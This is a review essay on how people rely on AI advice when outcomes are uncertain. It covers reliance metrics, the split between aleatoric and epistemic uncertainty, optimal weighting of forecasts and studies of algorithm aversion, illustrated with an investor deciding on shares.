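# Appropriate reliance on AI when outcomes are highly uncertain: strategies tried, strategies proposed and questions unresolved

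## Reliance, the two standard remedies, and kinds of uncertainty

Reliance on AI means following or using an AI system's advice when making a decision, as doctors, judges, recruiters and private investors can now do. Researchers in human-computer interaction study when people follow this advice, when they ignore it, and whether they would have done better the other way. Reliance is appropriate when a person uses the advice to the extent that it improves the decision, given what anyone can know at the time. Researchers have focused mostly on two remedies for inappropriate reliance: having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's, and showing them an explanation along with the advice. Whether either remedy helps when nobody can know the outcome in advance is less settled.

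Suppose an investor is deciding whether to buy shares in a company. She has read a summary of its latest results and thinks the price will probably fall, but an AI tool forecasts that it will rise over the next week. She has to decide today, and next week's price does not exist yet. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey of 18- to 40-year-olds by Britain's financial regulator, four in five less experienced investors have used AI for help with investing. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025), from the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, warns the public that no person or tool, including AI, can accurately predict financial markets.

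### Trust, reliance, and too much or too little of it

Trust is the investor's attitude to the tool, while reliance is what she does with its forecast. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from the automation researchers Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do.

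The field has often blurred the difference between trusting a system and relying on it. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of two studies that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and the other used a survey scale. If the two studies reach different conclusions about whether a feature "increases trust", their findings may not conflict, because they measured different things.

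Trust and reliance also don't always go together in practice. Our investor might distrust the tool but follow it because the market closes in ten minutes, or trust it but overrule it because she used to work in the industry. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The British survey may reflect the same gap. LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest* reported that 56% of respondents trust AI tools, but only 38% think it is fine to make an investment decision on AI-generated information alone. Some philosophers go further and argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it in the full sense, because a machine cannot betray anyone.

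Over-reliance means giving AI advice more weight than it deserves, and under-reliance means giving it less. Experimenters usually need something they can count, so they use cruder definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe in their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. By these definitions, if the investor follows the forecast and the share price drops, she over-relied, even if the forecast was the best anyone could have made that day. Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to define "appropriate" this way.

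### The usual experiment

Experiments on reliance come in two forms. In the one-stage form, which researchers also call concurrent or AI-first, the participant sees the case and the AI's recommendation together and then decides. She can adhere to the recommendation or override it, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, which gives four possible results. Adherence is ambiguous, because if an investor sees the forecast "rise" and buys, researchers can't tell whether the forecast influenced her or she would have bought anyway.

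The two-stage form (sequential, or human-first) deals with this by recording her view before she sees the AI's prediction. It comes from the judge-advisor system, a design in decision psychology in which one party advises and the other makes the final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) has a typical trial. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates her confidence from 1 to 7. She then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, and picks out the features the AI highlighted to show that she has read it. She then makes her final prediction and rates her confidence again.

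Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied a decision very close to the investor's. Participants read excerpts of about 50 words from summaries of companies' calls with analysts, with the company names removed. For each of 20 companies, they predicted the share price's movement over three days by setting a slider between -100 (it will fall) and 100 (it will rise). The slider's distance from zero served as a measure of confidence. Participants then saw an AI prediction with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80%, and set the slider again.

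Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-stage design and 4 used a one-stage design (some used both). Schoeffer and colleagues chose the one-stage design because in many real decisions people don't write down an answer before seeing the AI's, and because people who do may anchor on their answer, staying too close to it because it came first.

With a first and a final answer in hand, researchers can put a number on reliance. For yes-or-no decisions, Takayanagi and colleagues take only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and count the share in which the person switched. For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the AI's estimate that the person moves. Suppose the investor first puts next week's price at 100 pence, the AI's estimate is 140, and she settles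 on 130:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}} = \frac{130 - 100}{140 - 100} = 0.75$$

A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the AI's. The weight can also fall outside that range. A final estimate of 90 gives -0.25, because she moved away from the advice, and 150 gives 1.25, because she moved past it. As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes, the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI's estimate had been 101 and she had ended on 103, the weight would be 3, even though she had changed her estimate by only three pence. If the AI's estimate had been exactly 100, the weight would be undefined, although the matching advice might well have made her more confident.

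Researchers often discard the odd values. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate house prices and kept only weights between 0 and 1.2. This is a reasonable way to filter out random clicking, but it also excludes anyone who had a real reason to move away from the AI's advice.

There is a useful way to read the number. Suppose a person averages the two estimates according to how precise she thinks each one is. If she takes the AI's to be $r$ times as precise as her own, then, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* sets out, her weight of advice will be

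$$w = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

A weight of 0.75 therefore corresponds to $r = 3$, which means she is treating the AI as three times as precise as herself. The weight alone does not show whether the AI really is three times as precise. If its forecasts are only as good as hers, and the two make their mistakes independently, she should have gone halfway, to 120.

### Judging first, and explanations

The two-stage procedure began as a way to measure reliance and has also become a remedy. People who must commit to their own answer first have to look at the evidence, and they can then compare the AI's answer with theirs. *Thinking Twice* (2026) aims to move people from quick, intuitive thinking to slower, analytical thinking (psychologists' "System 1" and "System 2"). *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the AI-first workflow as one in which the person only has to decide whether to accept a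 recommendation that is already on the screen.

An explanation, in this research, is extra information about why the AI's recommendation came out as it did. It usually takes one of these forms:

- The features that mattered. The interface highlights the words or numbers that weighed most in the prediction, sometimes as a heatmap. The investor might see the phrase "record orders" in dark green.
- Similar past cases. She might see three earlier companies whose results read much the same, and what their shares did afterwards.
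- A written rationale. A paragraph of ordinary prose argues that demand is strong and the price should rise.

Researchers expected explanations to help because a person can check the reasons given. If the highlighted phrase is irrelevant, or the past cases are nothing like this one, she has grounds to overrule the forecast, and if the reasons are good, she has grounds to follow it. Scharowski and colleagues describe an older, looser hope that transparency would make people trust AI more and so rely on it more. These aims differ, because an explanation that made people follow bad advice more readily would achieve the second but fail at the first.

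Both remedies have a mixed record. Both also assume that a person who looks carefully can tell good advice from bad. That is plausible when the task is to spot a fake hotel review, but much less so when it is to predict the price of the share. The orders may really be at a record, and the AI may be right to give them weight, but the price may still fall because a central bank raises interest rates on Thursday. How much careful checking can achieve depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

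### Where the uncertainty comes from

Holstein and colleagues open with the example of a buyer who asks an aunt, an estate agent who knows rural houses, what a luxury city flat is worth. She gives a very wide range. It may be wide because she has never sold a flat like this one. That is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the adviser's knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce. Or the range may be wide because such flats sell for widely varying prices. That is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome itself and which more examples of the same kind would not remove.

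*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to medicine. Uncertainty is aleatoric when a patient's case is ambiguous, with several evidence-based treatments and no clear favourite in the literature. It is epistemic when the case is unlike anything in the AI's training data, even if it is otherwise ordinary. The difference matters for what a person should do next. It makes sense to look for a better-informed adviser when the uncertainty is epistemic. If it is aleatoric, such an adviser would be no surer working from the same facts, so it makes more sense to consider how much to risk.

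The usual formal statement splits the total uncertainty about an outcome $Y$, given the data $D$, into two parts. Let $J$ stand for whatever hidden fact about the world the adviser is missing:

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that would remain if the adviser were told $J$, and the epistemic part is how much being told $J$ would reduce the adviser's uncertainty.

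More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often describe it as the part that shrinks as data accumulate. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. There are two kinds of situation, and all the training data come from the first, where outcomes are coin flips. In the second, the outcome always equals a hidden bit $J$. A model's prediction for the second kind has one full bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew $J$ would have none. A million more examples of the first kind would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example of the second kind would remove it. Similarly, if an AI's data all come from years of low interest rates and it has to forecast a week when rates are high, more data from such years may not improve the part of the forecast that depends on how shares behave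 when rates are high.

The distinction between the two kinds also depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn against treating them as absolute, since a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, a takeover bid is random noise to a model that reads only company results, but some of that noise becomes predictable if the model also reads takeover news. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error that remains when a model is too simple to capture a pattern, however much data it gets. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, one school counts this error as aleatoric because no model in that class can remove it, while another does not, because a better class of model would.

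### Present facts, future facts and fixed answers

Tasks also differ, regardless of the adviser. Diagnostic tasks require a conclusion about the past or present that someone can verify, such as whether a patient has cancer, while prognostic tasks require a prediction. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) adds that the data for diagnostic tasks tend to include nearly all the relevant variables, while a future outcome may depend on things missing from the data. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, use this distinction to study what they call task uncertainty, which is how unpredictable a task's outcome is.

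The split is a good first cut, but the future is not always unpredictable. The time of tomorrow's high tide is a future fact, and anyone can look it up. For reliance, the more useful contrast is between an unpredictable outcome, which either does not exist yet or is beyond anyone's knowledge when the decision falls due, and a hard question with a fixed answer, which someone could check even though the person deciding does not know it. Next week's share price is an unpredictable outcome. So, for practical purposes, is the amount in a rival's sealed bid, although the rival wrote it down yesterday. (Some advice fits neither description. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer at all.)

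Some experiments are hard to classify, because a question can involve aleatoric uncertainty even when its answer is already recorded. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, the share prices had already moved, so the researchers could score answers immediately. But participants given 50 anonymous words had no way to find out what had happened, so for them the outcome was effectively unpredictable. In the study by Holstein and colleagues, the house prices were already in a data set, which makes each one a hard question with a fixed answer. But participants saw only the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the average local income, and houses that match on all four still sell for different amounts.

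The contrast matters most when someone judges the advice afterwards. One check shows whether the AI was right about a fixed answer, but one result shows very little about its forecast of an unpredictable outcome. Even if the AI's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that shares it gives a 60% chance of rising do rise 60% of the time, four in ten of those shares will still fall.

People also can't go by how unsure they feel. Alquist and Baumeister, in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, separate subjective uncertainty, which is not knowing the facts, from objective uncertainty, and a person can have plenty of either without the other. Someone asked whether 1,001 is a prime number may well call it fifty-fifty, but it is not prime, because it equals 7 times 143. If an AI supplies that factorisation, the person can confirm it with a pencil in a minute. By contrast, if our investor hears that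 the company has just reported record profits, she may become certain that the share will be higher next Friday, even though the price could still go either way.

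## What counts as appropriate reliance when good decisions can turn out badly

Most researchers count reliance as appropriate only when a person follows advice that turns out to be correct or rejects advice that turns out to be incorrect. This is reasonable for a hard question with a fixed answer, because a careful person might have worked out which advice was wrong, but it is much less reasonable for a prediction of next week's share price.

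### Grading people by the outcome

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the outcome-based definition into a pair of scores. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 take this approach, and another 10 use simpler counts of over-reliance and under-reliance. The scores require a two-stage process, and they leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. For yes-or-no questions, the scores are:

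$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person switched}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person did not switch}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the AI wrong}}$$

Someone who always ended up with the better of the two answers would score 1 on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the scores on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants who saw the AI's answers without explanations averaged 0.30 for AI reliance and 0.72 for self-reliance. This means they switched in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong, so they were hardly telling good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 0.72 to mean that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

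A person who switches at the same rate $s$ whether or not the AI is right will score $s$ for AI reliance and $1-s$ for self-reliance, so the two scores add up to 1. If the outcome is so unpredictable that nothing available beforehand separates the forecasts that will fail from those that will come true, everybody's scores add up to about 1, whatever they do. Always following the AI gives scores of 1 and 0, and never following it gives 0 and 1. Neither pair looks better, even if the AI is right far more often than the person.

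Schemmer and colleagues concede most of this. They distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random errors, which don't. If all the AI's errors are random, they write, people should always follow the AI if it does better than they do on average and never follow it if it does worse. They set this case aside as relatively simple, but their formal definition doesn't fit it. The definition counts reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. With purely random errors, the best anyone can do is equal the better of the two, so nobody's reliance would ever count as appropriate.

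*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) rejects judging reliance on AI by how the decision turned out, an approach it calls "outcome-graded." Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Under outcome grading, the lender was right to follow the advice for one applicant and wrong for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld also ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail.

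### A forecast that is right 70% of the time

Suppose the investor's AI forecasts either "rise" or "fall" and gives every forecast a 70% chance of being right. The AI is perfectly calibrated, and she knows nothing that would help her tell which forecasts are more likely to be right. If she rejects a forecast, she bets the other way.

| What she does | Advice followed | Decisions that turn out right | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
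|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every forecast | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Follows 70% of forecasts, picked at random | 70% | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Rejects every forecast | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Somehow foresees which forecasts will fail | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Following every forecast is her best available strategy, but it also produces the most "over-reliance", at 30% of all cases. If a researcher persuaded her to reject some forecasts at random, her over-reliance would fall to 21% and her decisions would get worse. If she rejected every forecast, her over-reliance would fall to zero.

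The 58% comes from Schoeffer and colleagues, who give the general formula. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and a person who can't tell its good advice from its bad follows a share $A$ of it, the expected share of right decisions is

$$A\,p + (1-A)(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $A = 0.7$, this gives $0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$. For any AI that does better than chance, the result increases with $A$, so such a person should follow all of the advice.

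Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless define over-reliance as following a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct. They reason that only someone who follows exactly 70% of this AI's advice could reach 100% accuracy. But that person would also have to know in advance which advice is wrong, and for anyone who doesn't, the target is misleading. By this definition, the investor who follows all the advice over-relies, while the one who follows a random 70% of it relies on it the right amount, despite being correct only 58% of the time.

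The same problem affects how Schoeffer and colleagues read real data. They reanalysed a study of recidivism prediction by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. With one type of explanation, participants followed 86% of its advice and were right 61.5% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that these participants over-relied on the AI, because 86% is more than 67%. But the participants overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice (10.0% of all decisions against 4.1%), so they would have been right more often if they had followed all of it. A designer who accepted the diagnosis of over-reliance might encourage people to override the AI more often, which would probably make their predictions worse.

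### Reliance and decision quality come apart

How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its advice. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3%, if they override only correct advice, to 100%, if they override only wrong advice.

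Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is 70% accurate, people can reach 70% accuracy in their final decisions while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice. They imagine testing two kinds of explanation on people who start out following half the advice and getting half their decisions right. One kind cuts the share followed to 30%, the other raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would think the explanations worked equally well. But people given the first kind choose as well as possible which advice to follow, given that they follow only 30% of it, while people given the second kind follow nearly everything and override only advice that was correct.

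Being able to tell when an AI is right doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. When it is wrong, they answer for themselves, and Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Avery ends up with 82% of the images right and Blake with 55%.

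Luck can also look like skill. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if 7 of an AI's 10 recommendations are correct, someone who follows 7 of the 10 at random has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI. When a study with few decisions per person reports that some people beat the AI, luck alone may explain the result.

### Comparing people with the best decision available

Fok and Weld's alternative is "strategy-graded" reliance, which means following the AI when it has the better chance of being right, whatever happens afterwards. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned a similar idea into something researchers can calculate. Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four average payoffs:

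- The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is what the person would get by picking either the AI or herself and sticking with that choice in every case, if she picked the better of the two.
- The rational benchmark, $R$, is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, works out the chance that each is right, and chooses accordingly.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$, is the payoff of an equally well-informed decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
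- $B$ is what the real person got.

The gap between $R$ and $B$ then splits into two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the investor and the AI disagree about 100 shares. For 60 of them, the AI has an 80% chance of being right. The other 40 are the subject of takeover rumours, which she reads and the AI doesn't, so its chance of being right on those is only 40%. Always following the AI would give 64 right decisions on average, which is the baseline. The benchmark is to follow it on the 60 and overrule it on the 40, which gives 72. If she follows the AI on 80 shares picked at random, she gets 58.4 right on average.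 If she followed it on the best 80 instead, she would average 68. Her reliance loss is $4/8 = 0.5$, and her discrimination loss is $9.6/8 = 1.2$. She follows the AI too often, but she loses more by ignoring the rumours when choosing where to follow it.

Even the ideal decision-maker gets 28 of the 100 wrong, and none of those counts as a loss. The framework also gives a sensible verdict on the investor who followed 70% of the forecasts at random. Her benchmark is 70% and she got 58%, and since all the forecasts were equally good, the whole shortfall comes from following too few of them. (Here the losses have to stay in percentage points. She has nothing to add to the AI, so $R$ equals $R_\varnothing$ and the formulas would divide by zero.)

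Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, as that team had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people generally more sceptical of it would hardly have helped. In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that this design was a poor way to look for complementarity.

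Only the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, involved unpredictable outcomes. Participants read profiles of defendants and predicted whether police would arrest them again. They did better against the benchmark when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no, which makes sense if much of what they knew was about how likely another arrest was.

The way researchers estimate the benchmark can introduce the hindsight that the framework was supposed to remove, and this problem is most serious for experiments like this one. If every case in the data is unique, each profile appears with only one outcome, so a benchmark calculated as if the data were complete assumes that every outcome could have been predicted from the profile. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper bound, and they also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their main results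 use the upper bound, though they report that the conclusions also hold with the grouped cases. For unpredictable outcomes I would put more weight on the lower bound, because the upper bound can count bad luck as a failure to discriminate.

### How much weight an uncertain forecast deserves

The framework of Guo and colleagues covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. With a numerical forecast, the investor can also choose a value between the two, and a short derivation gives the best one.

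Write next week's price as $Y = \mu + \varepsilon$. Here $\mu$ is the part that today's information could in principle predict, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that nobody can predict, with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The investor's estimate of $\mu$ has error variance $v_H$, and the AI's has error variance $v_{AI}$. Assume that neither estimate is biased, and that the two errors are independent of each other and of the noise. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of $w$ and her own a weight of $1-w$, her expected squared error is

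$$(1-w)^2 v_H + w^2 v_{AI} + \sigma^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $-2(1-w)v_H + 2w\,v_{AI} = 0$, and so

$$w^* = \frac{v_H}{v_H + v_{AI}}$$

The noise has dropped out. If her error variance is 4 and the AI's is 1, the best weight is 0.8, however unpredictable the price is. (This is the earlier formula $r/(1+r)$ with $r = 4$.)

Noise does, however, make the advice seem less helpful. Without noise, combining the estimates cuts her expected squared error from 4 to 0.8. With a noise variance of 100, the error falls only from 104 to 100.8. The reduction is 3.2 both times, but that is 80% of the error without noise and about 3% with it. She might well conclude from her results that the AI is useless, but giving it less weight would still increase her expected error.

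The AI's epistemic uncertainty is a reason to give its forecast less weight, because it raises $v_{AI}$, but aleatoric uncertainty that affects both forecasts equally is not. If interest rates jump to a level missing from the AI's data and its error variance rises from 1 to 12, the best weight on its forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.25. A wide range around a forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much weight it deserves, unless the investor knows why it is wide.

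The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent, since the investor and the AI may both have read the same summary of results. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who overlook this and treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence, which is known as correlation neglect. In an extreme case, the investor's error variance is 1 and the AI's estimate is her own plus extra random error, which brings its error variance to 4. The AI's estimate should then get a weight of 0. If she uses the formula for independent errors, she will give it a weight of 0.2, and her expected squared error (leaving out the noise) will rise from 1 to 1.12.

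In Amin and colleagues' model, advice helps even people who make this mistake, as long as the AI's information overlaps little with theirs. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With heavy overlap, it is always better to leave the decision to either the person or the AI alone. These are mathematical results, and how much real investors' information overlaps with an AI's is an empirical question.

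### Whose probabilities, and whose stakes?

The decision-theoretic definition is better than the outcome-based one for unpredictable outcomes, but it requires someone to supply probabilities. Guo and colleagues estimate them from records of many finished decisions. The investor has no such records when deciding, and past records may not apply to next week anyway.

Fok and Weld ask what information she should use instead. She could go by the AI's track record alone, but then she would follow the same adviser every time and could never beat the better of the two. She could add what she knows about this particular company. She could also consider the recommendation itself, since an AI that rarely predicts a rise may deserve more attention when it does. Whether reliance counts as appropriate can depend on which information she uses. In the example with 100 shares, following the AI on a share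 with takeover rumours is appropriate given its track record, but not given the rumours. It seems fair to expect her to know about the rumours if they were on the front page, but not if only a few insiders had heard them.

Experiments raise the same problem. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but showed each participant a set of reviews in which it was wrong half the time, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. A participant who sensibly assumed the AI was usually right would have scored badly on self-reliance.

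The definition also needs payoffs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an umbrella. Getting wet without one is a loss of 100, carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. Taking the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. Someone who hears that the chance is 40% should take it, even though it will probably stay dry. Someone who hates carrying umbrellas, and puts that loss at 150, should take one only if the chance is above 60%, so at 40% the two people make opposite choices while both using the forecast properly.

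The stakes can determine whether advice is worth having. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that a doctor should treat only if its probability passes some threshold. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease and the threshold is 30%. The doctor's examination and the AI's analysis use separate evidence, and each multiplies the odds by ten. Either one alone raises the probability to about 9%, which is too low to justify treatment. Together they raise it to about 50%, so the doctor should treat.

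An investor can choose her own stakes, but a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant can't expect everyone to agree on how bad a mistake would be. For such cases, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose checking the value of information under all proper scoring rules, which are the payoff schemes that reward people for reporting their honest probabilities. If one source of information is more valuable under every such scheme, the judge can prefer it without settling that disagreement. The judge must still decide where to set the threshold for detention, which is a question about values.

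Finally, the investor may not know how good the AI is. Suppose its error variance is 1 and hers is 4, but she thinks they are equally good and averages their estimates. Leaving out the noise, her expected squared error is 1.25, which is close to the ideal 0.8 and much better than the 4 she would get alone. But if the AI's variance is 16, averaging gives her an error of 5, and she would have done better to ignore it. In a noisy market, it can take many outcomes to find out which kind of AI she has, although some ways of combining opinions limit the added error even when nobody knows how good the AI is.

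## How people rely on AI when they are unsure

Experiments on how people use AI advice under uncertainty seem to contradict each other. In some, people reject an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, and they reject it more often as outcomes become less predictable. In others, people accept a chatbot's wrong answer even when they could have spotted the error with a minute's thought. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much they conflict.

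### Turning down a better forecaster

Work on under-reliance goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014), who studied what they called algorithm aversion. In five studies, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Participants who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. In one task, the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the algorithm's.

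This result is only about what people do after they see an algorithm make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, point out that other researchers cite the result as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general.

Anyone who watches an algorithm predict uncertain outcomes for long enough will see it make mistakes. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the domain was less predictable. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, participants in some of these studies chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. Extra uncertainty made perfect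 forecasts less likely, but it also made participants more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They did so because they thought their own forecast was more likely to be exactly right.

Noise that affects both forecasts equally is no reason to give the AI's forecast less weight, as the formula for the best weight showed. So if the aim is to keep errors small, these participants relied too little on the AI.

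### Why a small, certain error can feel worse than a gamble

Dietvorst and Bharti explain the pattern by diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Being off by two instead of zero feels like a big difference, while being off by 12 instead of 10 hardly matters. Suppose an error hurts by its square root. A human forecaster is off by either 0 or 9, with equal chance, and an algorithm is always off by 4. The average hurt is

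$$\text{human: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{9} = 1.5 \qquad \text{algorithm: } \sqrt{4} = 2$$

so people with this preference choose the human, even though the human's average error is 4.5 and the algorithm's is 4.

The same preference explains why noise puts people off a good algorithm. Suppose a share will either rise or fall by four pence next week, and nobody can know which. If the aim is to avoid large errors, the best forecast is no change, which will always be off by four pence. If our investor guesses a rise of four pence, she will be exactly right half the time and off by eight the other half. Her average error is the same as the algorithm's, but her average squared error is 32, compared with 16 for the algorithm. Under the square-root rule, however, her guess hurts less on average (1.41) than the algorithm's forecast (2). If the price moved predictably, the algorithm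 would be exactly right every week and she would have nothing to gain by guessing.

Whether guessing is a mistake depends on what errors cost. Someone entering a competition that pays only for the exact price should guess, but someone whose losses grow with the size of the error should not. In the 16 studies of *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) controlled what each error cost to separate people's preferences from their financial incentives.

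In one study, 505 participants compared two models over nine practice rounds. One model was exactly right in eight rounds and off by nine in the other. The second model was off by one in eight rounds and by eight in the remaining round. Both models earned the same on average under the payment scheme, but 86.5% of participants chose the first. In the next study, the payment scheme penalised squared error, so a model that was never exactly right earned more than one that was exactly right in six of the nine rounds. Still, 87% of participants chose the model that was sometimes right, which earned them about six cents less per prediction on average.

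People care about more than perfect answers, though. When Dietvorst offered a choice between a model that was always off by one and a model that was perfect in two of ten rounds and off by four or eight in the rest, 92% chose the steady model. The square-root rule predicts this too, since the hurt is 1 for the steady model and about 1.9 for the erratic one. The preference for likely outcomes also doesn't seem to come from confusion about numbers. In two studies where participants predicted the next value from a set of past values, those who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common value instead of the average.

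In the study closest to the investor's problem, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine". Each output depended on three visible inputs, plus or minus one at random. Participants made 20 practice predictions, seeing the right answer and a statistical model's prediction after each one. They then chose whether their own next prediction or the model's would set their bonus. In one condition the model left out the random part, so it was always off by one. In the other it added or subtracted one at random, so it was off by zero or two. The average error and average bonus were the same for both versions, but 36% of participants chose the model when it was always off by one, and 51% chose it when it was off by zero or two.

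The 15-point gap is good evidence for diminishing sensitivity, but that explanation leaves much of the participants' behaviour unexplained. They were off by 1.77 on average in practice, compared with 1.00 for the model, and only 2% of them did better than it. Even when the model's errors had the pattern people prefer, about half still chose their own predictions. Dietvorst's explanation, reported by Chicago Booth, is that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets some performance goal, when they should ask whether it would do better than they would. This could account for some of those choices. Any ambitious goal is harder to meet in an unpredictable domain.

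There is also some evidence against diminishing sensitivity. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey about automated decisions in areas such as credit scoring, found no sign of it, and no link between people's willingness to take risks and the errors they would accept. But the survey measured how many wrong decisions people would tolerate, rather than how they respond to the size of the error in a single numerical forecast, so it is only weak evidence against Dietvorst's account of numerical forecasts.

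### Accepting an answer that is wrong

Salimzadeh and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what Dietvorst and Bharti found. They gave 258 people a trip-planning task and varied how much information it involved (its complexity) and how unpredictable its outcome was (its uncertainty). On complex and uncertain tasks, people relied on the AI more, but their reliance was less appropriate. Their trust in the AI did not change, so this is another case in which trust and reliance did not move together.

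The increase in reliance may have been reasonable, since an AI that does some of the planning is more useful when a trip is complex and there is more to plan. The fall in appropriate reliance is also hard to interpret, because outcome-based scores work badly when outcomes are unpredictable.

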